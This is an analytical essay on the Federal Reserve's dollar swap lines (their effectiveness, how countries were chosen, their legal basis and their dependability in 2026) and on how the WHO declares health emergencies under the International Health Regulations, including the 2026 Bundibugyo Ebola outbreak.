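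The ECB and the central banks of the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland drew $206 billion in the week to 25 March. Lending through all the lines peaked at $449 billion on 27 May. Exante Data calculates that loans grew by $439 billion in March and April 2020, against $432 billion in September and October 2008. Once large-scale lending began, the Fed therefore supplied dollars about as fast in 2008 as in 2020. Most of the time saved in 2020 came from deciding sooner whether to lend, to whom and on what terms.

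The largest borrower in 2008 was the ECB, but in 2020 it was the Bank of Japan, which drew as much as $226 billion, about half the total and equal to 4.4% of Japan's economy. Japanese institutions had bought many dollar assets since the earlier crisis, while European banks had more capital and fewer dollar debts. The nine temporary lines mattered less than in the earlier crisis, with a peak of $47 billion compared with $96 billion. The $47 billion was still slightly more than the net amount lent worldwide in 2020 by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which usually lends to governments short of foreign currency.

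The first 84-day loans came due in June. By 6 August less than $100 billion remained outstanding, and by early October less than $10 billion. The Fed extended the temporary lines three times before letting them lapse at the end of 2021.

### Did the lines work?

Dollars became cheaper to borrow after both interventions, but this is weak evidence that the swap lines worked. The Fed lends abroad when markets are at their worst, and markets tend to improve from that point. It also usually takes other measures at the same time. On the same Sunday in March 2020, it cut its main interest rate almost to zero and promised to buy at least $700 billion of bonds. To isolate the effect of the swap lines, researchers have most often compared currencies whose central banks had a line with currencies whose central banks did not.

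For 2008, Sheets and colleagues rely on a study by William Allen and Richhild Moessner (2010), who judged the lines very effective but found that money-market premiums narrowed substantially only after the Fed removed the limits on 13 October. This suggests that a large but limited line may do much less than an unlimited one, because banks can still fear being left out. But within the same few days, European governments promised to guarantee bank debt and the United States announced that it would put $250 billion of capital into its banks, so any of these measures could have calmed lenders.

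South Korea offers a better test, because its central bank lent dollars from two sources. Naohiko Baba and Ilhyock Shim (2011), also cited by Sheets and colleagues, found that loans funded by the Fed's swap line eased the strain in the market for exchanging won and dollars, while loans from Korea's own reserves did not. They suggest that lending out reserves did not reassure traders because it left Korea with less to cover its other foreign debts. Evidence from one country over a few months can't settle the matter, but it supports the reply to Poole that borrowed dollars may help more in a panic than dollars a country already owns.

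The evidence is weaker for Brazil, Mexico and Singapore, which hardly used their lines. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha (2009) found that the cost of insuring against default in the four emerging economies that received lines in October 2008 fell when the Fed announced them. But it had already begun to fall, and it also fell, though by less, in emerging economies that received no lines. Sheets and colleagues think the announcement may have raised confidence everywhere. The same figures would also appear if the lines had done little and markets were recovering for other reasons.

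Bahaj and Reis avoid some of these difficulties by studying the price cut of 30 November 2011, when the lines were already open and only the margin changed. If a swap line puts a ceiling on the swap basis, the cut should have lowered the highest premiums for currencies with a line, compared with those of other rich countries without one, and it did. Bahaj and Reis also found that banks with access to the lines bought more dollar bonds issued by companies after the cut. A bank is more willing to own a dollar bond if it knows the most it would pay to keep financing it. The benefit therefore reached American companies that borrow by issuing bonds, as well as foreign banks. This is the most convincing evidence that the ceiling works, but the effect of a half-point price cut in a nervous market is weak evidence of how much worse 2008 would have been with no lines.

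Choi and colleagues bring together several studies of the 2020 swap lines, mostly by New York Fed economists assessing their own institution's work. One compares the swap basis around each announcement with its average over the two days before. The announcements of 15 and 19 March did not lower the basis significantly more for currencies with lines than for others. The promise of daily auctions on 20 March had more effect, though it only slowed the rise. The arrival of the money mattered more. After allowing for swings in the stock market, the researchers found that the one-week basis improved when dollars from the daily auctions reached the banks. The three-month basis did not improve significantly, even when the banks received 84-day loans.

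These findings suggest that a central bank cannot end a panic merely by promising to lend. In March 2020 banks already knew that the five permanent lines existed, so they may have learned little from the announcements.

A longer comparison covers 21 currencies from January to June. Between early March and early April, the average basis rose for all types of currency, but significantly less for those with swap lines. It also became more sensitive to bad news in both groups, though the increase was smaller for currencies with lines. By June the average basis had returned to its pre-pandemic level in both groups. The difference in March may show that the lines helped, but countries with swap lines also tend to have bigger banks and more heavily traded currencies, which might have protected them anyway. The later recovery among currencies without lines could reflect the FIMA repo facility, dollars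 spreading from one market to the next, or the Fed's bond purchases.

The swap lines also sent dollars back to the United States. When American companies drew on their credit lines in March 2020, the US branches of foreign banks had to find the money. Branches whose parent banks could bid at a foreign central bank's dollar auction received more funding from those parents, and the increase was larger for branches that needed it more. This pattern is harder to attribute to bond purchases or interest rate cuts, because those measures applied to every branch, whether or not its parent could bid at an auction. In the earlier crisis, European banks had instead taken dollars out of their American branches.

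The studies support the claim that swap lines lower the cost of dollars for banks that can use them, above all for short loans. But they don't show how much of the recovery in 2008 or 2020 would have happened without the lines. Choi and colleagues concede that nobody can cleanly separate each measure's effect when so many came at once. Bacchetta and colleagues expect the lines to matter most in very large shocks, which is also when governments and central banks take the most other measures.

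### What the other central banks did

The Fed supplied all the dollars but left foreign central banks to lend them to the banks based in their countries. Early in the crisis, it had considered lending to those banks directly, against collateral held abroad. Geithner told the FOMC in September 2007 that a home central bank would be better at distinguishing a bank that was short of cash from one that was bankrupt.

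The central banks that borrowed dollars from the Fed decided how to use them. The Fed generally expected them to distribute the dollars through open auctions, but in October 2008 it let the Swiss National Bank use a large amount to buy troubled assets from UBS, Switzerland's biggest bank. In 2020, the move from weekly to daily auctions depended on staff in several cities being ready to run them. The euro area's central banks share the debt to the Fed, whichever country's banks receive the dollars. Exante Data estimates that by the end of May 2020, Luxembourg's banks had borrowed dollars equal to 3.8% of the country's GDP, and the Netherlands' banks 2.5%.

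Central banks did not always coordinate their policies. In July 2008, two months before Lehman failed, the ECB raised its interest rate to fight inflation, while the Fed was still trying to contain the crisis. After September, the central banks announced most steps together and described the problem in similar words. Sheets and colleagues believe that this show of unity itself calmed markets, but they do not measure the effect, which would be hard to do.

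In April 2009 the central banks of the euro area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan agreed to lend the Fed euros, pounds, Swiss francs and yen in case American banks ran short of them. The Fed had never drawn on these lines by the time the pandemic began.

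## Who could borrow dollars, who could not, and who decided

By late October 2008, nine foreign central banks, all in rich economies, could borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve. On 28 October, Federal Reserve staff asked the Federal Open Market Committee to add five more. The committee approved a line for New Zealand without discussion. The debate over the other four (Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore) takes up nearly thirty pages of the transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008*.

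The full committee had to vote because of an unwritten understanding from September. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* (2026), the Foreign Currency Subcommittee could open swap lines by itself only for the G10, a group of rich countries.

### Choosing four countries

Nathan Sheets, who presented the proposal, said the staff looked for countries large enough for trouble there to spread. A country also had to have run sensible policies, so that its difficulties came from the panic elsewhere and not from its own mistakes, and a swap line had to be able to help. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea each had an economy of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a major financial centre. Sheets conceded that "any line you draw will have an element of arbitrariness to it".

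The staff did not require rich countries to pass the size test they applied to others. New Zealand, with a far smaller economy, would have failed it, but the staff recommended a swap line for the country because its banks needed dollars and because the line would complement those for other advanced economies.

The four newcomers also got stricter terms. Each could borrow up to $30 billion, but only $5 billion at a time. The subcommittee had to approve each loan, and the borrower had to announce how it was distributing the money. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed asked whether Brazil could use its line to buy bad assets from a bank, as Switzerland was doing for UBS. Sheets said he was not prepared to give the four "carte blanche".

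None of the four had immediate plans to borrow. Mexico's central bank governor, Guillermo Ortiz, had told the Fed that his own reserves would be his first, second and third lines of defence. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed asked what reserves were for if countries didn't use them at a time like this.

The answers he got were mostly about the United States. Donald Kohn, the vice chairman of the Fed's board, pointed out that these countries also owned bonds issued by the American mortgage agencies, and that dumping them would "feed back on our mortgage markets". Geithner said that issuing the world's reserve currency came with burdens. He added that the Fed had an interest in helping other countries manage their dollar debts, but no obligation to do so.

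The Fed has to argue this way because Congress gave it domestic goals, chiefly high employment and stable prices. It can justify lending to Mexico if a Mexican crisis would put Americans out of work, but not because Mexicans would suffer. A country whose collapse would barely affect the United States therefore has a weak claim, even if it badly needs the money.

Jeffrey Lacker and Eric Rosengren proposed that the Fed lend against Treasury bonds instead of the borrower's own currency. Rosengren saw that this would also spare the Fed from choosing among countries. Any central bank with enough Treasuries at the New York Fed could borrow, and the others could go to the IMF. Kohn worried that demanding such collateral would stigmatize the borrowers, and Richard Fisher thought it would insult them. Bernanke objected that the Fed would have to renegotiate everything, and he hoped to announce the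 lines the next day alongside a new IMF lending facility. Rosengren's idea closely resembles the FIMA repo facility that the Fed opened in 2020, more than eleven years later.

The committee worried more about further requests than about losing money. Sheets thought default very unlikely but called a flood of new requests a more notable risk. Officials at the Treasury and the State Department had warned him of a "pile on" effect. Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed predicted that once the Fed had accepted these four, the next request would bring two more. When Fisher asked whether other countries had already made requests, Sheets said that they had, and that the staff had done "everything we possibly can to discourage it". The names of those countries are redacted in the published transcript.

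Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed called the proposal "a very slippery slope" and disliked having to ask the State Department which countries could have a swap line. He and Stern reluctantly voted for it, making the vote unanimous. The committee agreed to set a high bar for adding any other country and to require approval from the full FOMC. The Fed added no more countries during that crisis or in 2020.

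### The countries the Fed turned down

The Fed refused swap lines to at least seven central banks between 2007 and 2010. Sahasrabuddhe's *Bankers' Trust*, a history of cooperation among central bankers, lists them as those of Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey.

Sheets described Iceland's case to the FOMC. Iceland had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion, which was 5–10% of its GDP. But its banks owed about $170 billion, more than eight times the country's annual output, and depositors and lenders had lost confidence in them. The staff concluded that the requested line would have been too small to stop the run. It would also have been hard to justify under Bagehot's rule that a lender of last resort should help sound banks, since there was good reason to doubt that Iceland's were sound.

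India's exclusion is harder to explain. Its economy was also worth more than $1 trillion, and Sheets named it as the next country for which "you could make a case". He left it out because its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world. Fisher thought Chile's close ties to the United States might justify a line even though its economy was tiny.

The Fed expected the IMF to help most of the countries it turned away. Geithner told the committee that the IMF's new facility, which would offer quick loans with few conditions, would make it much less awkward to limit the swap lines to certain countries. No country borrowed from the facility, and the IMF closed it the following March. Weaker countries, including Iceland and Hungary, had to accept ordinary IMF programmes, which require governments to change their policies. Hungary could also borrow up to €5 billion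 from the ECB against euro-denominated bonds, but the ECB did not lend it dollars.

Other countries relied on their reserves or on their neighbours. Sahasrabuddhe notes that Japan offered dollar lines to India and Indonesia. Japan's finance ministry still has swap lines with both and with five other Asian countries. China began building its own network in 2009. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 17 countries that have drawn on Chinese lines, 13 of them to bolster their reserves.

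Central Banking's *Swap lines with PBoC outnumber those with ECB by factor of three* (2026) cites a survey of central banks in which one respondent complained of limited access to dollar swaps. A swap line with the People's Bank of China would at best partly solve this problem, because it supplies renminbi. A central bank whose commercial banks owe dollars would still have to find someone willing to exchange the renminbi for dollars.

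### Explaining the choice

Much of the research on the Fed's choices looks at how much money American banks had at stake in each country. The economists Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha and the political scientists Lawrence Broz and Daniel McDowell all stress this exposure. Sahasrabuddhe measures it by each country's share of American banks' foreign claims in December 2007 and agrees that it is a key predictor of which countries got a swap line.

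American banks' exposure does not explain every decision. The Fed refused a line to India, where those banks had far more at stake than in several countries that received one, and gave a line to New Zealand, where they had very little at stake. A severe dollar shortage did not guarantee a line either. Of the 15 economies with the largest shortages, four (Chile, Iceland, India and Turkey) asked for a line and were refused.

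American banks' exposure to a country is also hard to separate from the size of its economy, because they lend more in large economies. Mexico qualifies by either measure. The transcript supports both explanations, since Sheets talked mainly about size and the danger of spillovers, and American banks' losses abroad are one form of spillover. With only 21 known requests, a statistical analysis is unlikely to show which mattered more.

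Diplomacy seems to have helped confirm a list that the staff had drawn up mainly on economic grounds. Bernanke had spoken to the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, and the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, and reported that they agreed on these four countries from both an economic and "a diplomatic perspective". Fisher, a former trade negotiator, assessed the four partly on diplomatic grounds, and voted for Brazil even after calling it "the dodgiest of the lot". But friendship with the United States did not guarantee a line. The Fed refused Iceland and Turkey, which were NATO allies, and Chile, which had a free trade agreement with the United States.

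Sahasrabuddhe adds personal trust as a factor, based on interviews with Bernanke, his British, European, Japanese and Indian counterparts, and many of their deputies. Several described governors settling the outlines of a swap line with each other by phone before consulting their own institutions. The governors knew each other from regular meetings at the BIS in Basel, where the private dinners mattered as much as the formal sessions. Bernanke had also made a point of getting to know Ortiz soon after becoming chairman.

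Personal relationships between central bankers explain how quickly the first swap lines came together better than they explain who received one. The governors who met most often in Basel tended to run the central banks of the biggest financial centres, which had the strongest economic case for a line anyway. People who helped manage a crisis may also remember their friendships as more decisive than they were. Still, Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a more modest, plausible claim. He said that such arrangements do eventually get done, but that it is hard to do them fast without personal relationships.

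### A law that doesn't mention swap lines

The Fed opens swap lines under Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, which covers its purchases and sales in financial markets. The section does not directly address lending dollars to foreign central banks. *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (Perry, 2020), an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the Fed therefore lacked the authority to build its swap network.

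The Fed's reading of Section 14 dates from the early 1960s. At the time, the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, and the Fed used swap lines to discourage them from asking for the gold. In 2007 the Fed applied the same reading to emergency loans for foreign banking systems, and in 2013 to swap lines with no end date. Perry calls the permanent lines a "democratically unsanctioned incursion into the realm of foreign affairs".

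The Fed defends the swap lines by arguing that Congress has known about them since 1962 and has never restricted them. Perry replies that Congress has amended the relevant parts of the Act several times without approving the lines in their present form. Silence is usually weak evidence of consent, but it carries more weight after 2008. In the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, Congress tightened the Fed's emergency lending powers and ordered an audit of its crisis programmes that specifically included the swap lines, and it could easily have banned or limited the lines in the same law. The Fed's position is therefore stronger than the text of Section 14 alone suggests, though explicit authorisation from Congress would make it much safer.

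If Congress won't supply one, Perry would move the lines to Section 13(3), which lets the Fed lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances". This would bring more disclosure and a clearer legal basis, but Perry admits it would also have significant drawbacks. An emergency power fits badly with lines that stay open in calm years. Since 2010 the Fed has also needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for any programme under Section 13(3), so the change would give an elected administration a veto over which countries could borrow.

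### Was there time to ask anyone else?

A dozen unelected officials decided which countries could borrow dollars in a panic, and the public had to wait years to read their reasons. Members of Congress accused the Fed of bailing out foreign banks. At a hearing in 2009, Congressman Alan Grayson asked Bernanke which institutions had received $533 billion lent through the swap lines, and Bernanke said he didn't know. The Fed lends only to central banks and lets them choose the final borrowers, which protects it from losses but also makes it less accountable.

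The best reply is that no wider body could have acted in time. On 29 September 2008, the day the central banks expanded the swap lines for the fourth time in twelve days, the House of Representatives voted down a rescue plan for American banks and did not pass it until four days later. Congress would probably not have rescued foreign banks any faster. The IMF could lend about $250 billion, less than half of what the swap lines had outstanding at their peak. Sheets told the FOMC he was astonished that the IMF had put together its new facility so quickly.

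That reply justifies the September decisions better than the later ones. By 28 October the Fed had been talking to the four emerging economies for some time, and it had time to consult two government departments and the head of the IMF before voting. In 2013, when the six central banks made their lines permanent, hardly anyone was borrowing. Congress had ample time to decide which kinds of country could have a line and on what terms, while leaving the Fed to judge when to lend. It didn't, and the Fed has made both decisions ever since.

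### How dependable the lines look in 2026

Foreign governments have recently had more reason to wonder who makes these decisions. Reuters reported in March 2025 that some European officials were questioning whether they could still rely on the Fed for dollars under President Trump, although they thought the Fed was very unlikely to refuse.

Later that year the US Treasury offered Argentina a $20 billion swap line from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a pool of nearly $220 billion that the Treasury controls. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was an ally of Trump and faced a falling currency and a difficult election. *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026), an article in Fortune, notes that administrations have long used this fund for diplomacy. The Argentine line is therefore weak evidence about the Fed's own lending, but it did show other governments that dollars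 were available to the administration's allies.

The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, which cut off much of the Gulf states' dollar income and weakened the currencies of some Asian importers. On 22 April Scott Bessent told senators that allies in both regions had asked for swap lines, according to Reuters' *Bessent says Gulf, Asian allies request swap lines* (2026). Two days later he wrote that permanent lines could help create "new U.S. dollar funding centers in the Gulf and Asia", as Kitco's *US discussing dollar swap lines with Gulf and Asian partners* (2026) reports. He also presented them as a way to strengthen the dollar against rival payment systems.

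Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* (2026) calls such a line a novel use of an old power, because the Fed opened its earlier lines out of fear that a dollar shortage abroad would damage American banks. That reason hardly applies to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a wealthy country whose trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said that a line would be "an elite matter" and "not about bailing out". He then listed the five central banks that have permanent lines with the Fed. By mid-June the UAE and the United States had not reached a deal.

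Researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Bove quotes, urged the administration to keep political lending within the Treasury's limited fund. The Fed can create unlimited dollars, so an administration that could direct its swap lines would have an unlimited foreign aid budget. The researchers also expect governments and markets to use the dollar less if emergency access starts to depend on politics. That shift would take years, because companies and banks can't quickly replace trillions of dollars in debt. Bessent's case for more lines omits this risk.

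The Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, has done little to settle the matter. Warsh, whom Trump appointed and who took office in May 2026, said at his confirmation hearing that the Fed should be independent in setting interest rates. But he said its officials were "not entitled to the same special deference" in international finance, where he promised to work with the administration and Congress. As a Fed governor in October 2008, Warsh voted for the four emerging-market lines. He said at that meeting that the bar for others should be high, but that the committee "shouldn't overstate what that bar is" because circumstances could change quickly.

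Bessent's request for a higher FIMA limit, made to help Japan support the yen, is an early test. Money, Banking and Financial Markets explains that the decision belongs to the Foreign Currency Subcommittee, whose only members are the Fed's chair, its vice chair and the president of the New York Fed. A majority of the FOMC could take the power back, so Warsh can't ignore his colleagues, but they would have to act to stop him. The post also describes a similar dispute in 1995, when the Clinton administration wanted the Fed's help with a rescue of Mexico and Alfred Broaddus of the Richmond Fed told the FOMC that he saw the plan as "a raid on our independence".

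The five central banks with permanent lines still look fairly safe. Their contracts have no end date, and a refusal during a panic would lead their countries' banks to sell American assets, which would hurt the United States too. But the Fed can refuse any loan, so the lines depend on the judgement of the people running it. The nine central banks that had temporary lines in 2008 and 2020 have a good precedent for getting them again, but the Fed has not promised to offer them. For everyone else, good relations with the White House may now matter more than the criteria Sheets set out in 2008, at least for getting money from the Treasury.

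The ECB is trying to make euros easier to borrow. Its president, Christine Lagarde, said on 20 November 2026 that ECB swap lines would become more accessible, according to Anadolu Agency's *ECB Başkanı Lagarde* (2026). She added that more than 30 central banks had shown interest in a facility that lends euros against collateral, which the ECB made permanent and opened to central banks worldwide in February. The ECB will review its rules for swap lines over the coming months (Koroes, *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*, 2026). Some academics want it to become a global lender of last resort, but it could do that only for borrowers who owe euros, so a German bank that owes dollars would still need the Fed.

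## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

A central bank that is short of dollars has good reason to tell the Federal Reserve, but a government with a new disease on its territory may want to keep quiet because other countries may turn away its travellers and exports. Much of the International Health Regulations deals with this problem. The text now in force for most countries, which appears in the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sets out a procedure that starts in a local clinic and can end with the Director-General declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

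### Eleven questions

Suppose nine adults in a provincial city develop severe pneumonia within ten days. None have died, and tests rule out influenza and the usual bacteria. Two are nurses who treated earlier patients, and another came back from a trade fair abroad two weeks before falling ill.

The hospital must report the cases to local health officials, who pass them up to the national government. National officials then have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, using a decision chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. They must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS, the severe respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other known diseases, they must answer a set of questions to decide whether to notify the WHO.

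The same questions apply to any other event that might concern foreign countries, even if nobody knows the cause. In 2024 the WHO's members added a phrase about clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause", which describes the nine patients.

The chart has eleven questions, grouped under four criteria. One "yes" meets a criterion, and a government must notify the WHO of any event that meets two or more.

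| Criterion | What the questions ask | The nine patients |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact | Are there many cases or deaths for this place and time? Could the impact be high? Does the country need outside help? | Yes. The annex lists cases among health staff as a sign of high impact. |
| Unusual or unexpected | Is the event unusual? Is it unexpected? | Yes. Nobody knows the cause. |
| Risk of international spread | Are there linked events abroad? Could the disease cross a border? | Yes. The disease is spreading locally, and one patient had recently been abroad. |
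| Risk of travel or trade restrictions | Have similar events led to restrictions? Could traded goods be the source? Is there an international gathering or heavy tourism? Have foreign officials or media asked about it? | Yes. SARS led to travel restrictions. |

The cluster meets all four criteria, though the first two would have been enough. The government therefore has to notify the WHO even though no one has died. It can't wait for a laboratory to find the cause, because an unknown cause counts in favour of reporting. The same principle would suit AI incidents, since engineers may need days to find the cause.

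The threshold for notifying the WHO is low. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease among dozens of guests at a popular beach resort would meet two criteria, even though the disease is a well-understood pneumonia that people catch from contaminated water and almost never from each other. The number of cases would make the outbreak serious, and the annex lists "intense international tourism" as a sign that restrictions may follow. A notification does not declare an emergency, however, and the WHO may conclude that the event needs no international response.

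The chart is weak because it gives no numerical definitions of "serious", "unusual" and "significant", and the officials who interpret these words work for the government that stands to lose from a notification. If they decided that the nurses had caught seasonal influenza and that the laboratory had made a mistake, they could answer "no" to most of the questions.

Once it has made its assessment, the government has 24 hours to notify the WHO, through an office that must be reachable at all times. It must then keep sending laboratory results, counts of cases and deaths, and details of its control measures. The WHO should therefore hear of an urgent event within three days of the report reaching national officials. No deadline in hours covers the period before that. Local officials must report "immediately", but doctors may not realise that their patients share a disease, or a mayor may not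 want to pass on bad news.

### When a government does not report

The WHO can use reports from any source, such as doctors or newspapers, without waiting for the affected country to notify it. Other governments must also tell it, within 24 hours if practicable, when they find a case that has crossed a border. If one of the nine patients had infected a visitor who then flew home, the visitor's government might have been the first to tell the WHO.

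Before the WHO acts on an unofficial report, it must ask the country concerned to verify the report. The country has 24 hours to reply and send whatever information it has. The WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government declines the offer and the risk is great enough, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries, after taking the government's views into account. Until the 2024 amendments, the text used the weaker "may".

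The WHO's strongest means of pressure on a government that won't cooperate is its power to warn other countries without that government's agreement. But the WHO can only warn them about facts it already has. A government can meet the 24-hour deadline for replying to the WHO while giving almost no information, and the WHO can't send investigators unless the government lets them in.

The WHO also may not make the details of a notification generally available to other governments until one of several conditions is met. The main ones are that the Director-General has declared a PHEIC, that the WHO has confirmed international spread, or that control measures look unlikely to succeed. Confidentiality reduces the harm a government risks by reporting early, but it also means that a neighbouring country may not learn about the first cases in time to look for more.

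### Who decides

The regulations define a PHEIC as an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and could require a coordinated international response. The definition includes no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. Many outbreaks could qualify, so the Director-General has wide discretion.

If the Director-General thinks a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is occurring, he must consult the country where the event is happening. If they agree, he asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The Director-General makes the final decision in either case, so the country has no veto.

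The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be an expert whom the affected country has nominated. That country can put its case to the committee but can't ask for a postponement to prepare. Directors-General have gone against the committee's advice only once in more than fifteen years.

The committee meets in private and publishes a short summary, whereas the FOMC releases full transcripts after five years. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the committee does its job, including whether the experts applied only the legal definition or also considered how a declaration would affect the country's trade. A declaration brings attention and offers of help, but it can also prompt the travel bans the country fears.

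In May 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, acted before the committee had met. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda both confirmed outbreaks of the Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola, on 15 May. According to the WHO, Tedros consulted both countries and determined on 16 May that the event was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that he announced this on 17 May and issued temporary recommendations on 22 May, after the committee had advised him.

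The WHO could hardly have decided much faster after the laboratory results, but the results came late. By 16 May, the Congolese province of Ituri already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had probably been spreading for weeks before anyone identified it.

### What a declaration sets in motion

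The Director-General issues temporary recommendations after declaring an emergency. He can advise governments to screen travellers, trace the contacts of infected people, quarantine those contacts or refuse entry to people who are ill. He must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well. The recommendations lapse after three months unless he renews them. He issued a new set for Ebola in August, which appears in the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and the WHO (2026) updated its advice again in November.

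A declaration also lets the WHO share what the affected government has reported. The WHO must coordinate the international response and, under the 2024 amendments, help countries get the vaccines, medicines and tests they need. Governments have agreed to assist one another, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

Governments may go further than the WHO advises. Suppose the WHO recommends keeping borders open to the country with the pneumonia cluster, and a neighbour bans all flights from it. Under Article 43 of the regulations, the neighbour must inform the WHO within 48 hours, explain the scientific reasons for the ban and review it within three months. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the affected country can ask for talks, but the neighbour can keep the ban. The two countries would go to binding arbitration only if both had agreed to it.

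The WHO therefore can't promise governments that they won't face retaliation for reporting honestly. In its Ebola advice of May 2026, it told countries not to close their borders, arguing that closures "have no basis in science" and drive travellers to crossings that nobody monitors, but it had no means of enforcing that advice. A health minister may reasonably give more weight to what happened to the last country that reported an outbreak than to the treaty.

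A declaration brings little money. In the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, developing countries asked for a new fund but got a "Coordinating Financial Mechanism", which helps countries find existing sources of money and encourages donors to give more. The WHO can offer to send experts, but they need the government's permission to enter. A government that hides an outbreak breaks its treaty obligations, but the regulations contain no penalty. The amendments created a committee of all the member states to support implementation and require it to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way.

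The Ebola epidemic shows how much can go wrong after a prompt declaration. By 17 November 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The WHO called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The virus also had no approved vaccine or treatment when the outbreak began. The declaration could not solve either problem, though the IHR can't fairly be blamed for them.

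### A second level of alarm

In 2020 the PHEIC was the only level of alarm in the regulations, and the word "pandemic" had no legal force in them. On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To reach it, an event must already be a PHEIC, its cause must be a communicable disease, and it must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
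2. It exceeds what health systems in those countries can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action involving whole governments and societies.

The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. In May 2026 he decided that the Ebola epidemic was a PHEIC but did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

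A pandemic emergency has few legal effects of its own, because the articles on temporary recommendations, international coordination and access to medicines apply to every PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". It is mainly a signal, and it is unclear whether a second signal will help. Governments that would ignore a PHEIC can ignore a pandemic emergency too, and some may start to take a PHEIC less seriously and wait for a pandemic emergency before doing anything expensive. An "early action alert" below the level of a PHEIC might have been more useful to a government that wanted to prepare before the danger was certain, but the WHO's members rejected that proposal.

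The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, but eleven countries rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said they needed parliamentary approval, and they can withdraw their rejections once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections, mostly that the regulations interfered with national sovereignty. The new rules were due to take effect a year later for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier change to the timetable for amendments.

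A country that rejected the amendments is still bound by the older text, which requires it to notify the WHO of dangerous events. But it has not accepted the new level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, so the legal effect of such a declaration in that country is uncertain.

The United States started the negotiations in January 2022 by proposing broad changes to strengthen the regulations. It later rejected the result and, by its own account, left the WHO in January 2026. The regulations allow states outside the WHO to take part but have no clause on members that leave, so the United States may still have to report outbreaks under the older text. If a new influenza strain appeared on an American farm, the government's response could show whether it accepts that obligation.

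### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is a separate treaty that relies on the Director-General's declarations under the IHR and has no emergency declaration of its own. It deals more with preparation and with access to vaccines and medicines. It does not bind any government yet, although the WHO describes it as legally binding. Governments can't sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and they missed their May 2026 target for finishing that annex. They now aim to have it ready for the Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

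Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, they would get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. This could encourage countries to report outbreaks honestly, because a country that reported a new virus would still risk losing tourists but would also have a claim on the vaccine.

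*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators had not yet agreed on which pathogens the annex would cover, what a country must do when it finds one, or which laboratories and databases would take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks.

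After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Diplomats tend to describe their negotiations optimistically, and these talks had already missed one deadline.

### Africa's own alarm

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of continental security" without waiting for the WHO. African governments gave it this power in 2022. Many African health leaders believed the WHO had acted late against Ebola in 2014 because the victims were African, and they had just seen rich countries buy up the early COVID-19 vaccines.

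Africa CDC first used the power on 13 August 2024, when mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, was spreading in more than a dozen African countries. The WHO declared a PHEIC the next day. Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene the Emergency Committee, so the African declaration probably did not force the WHO to act. In September, the two organisations published a joint plan for the continent with a single budget.

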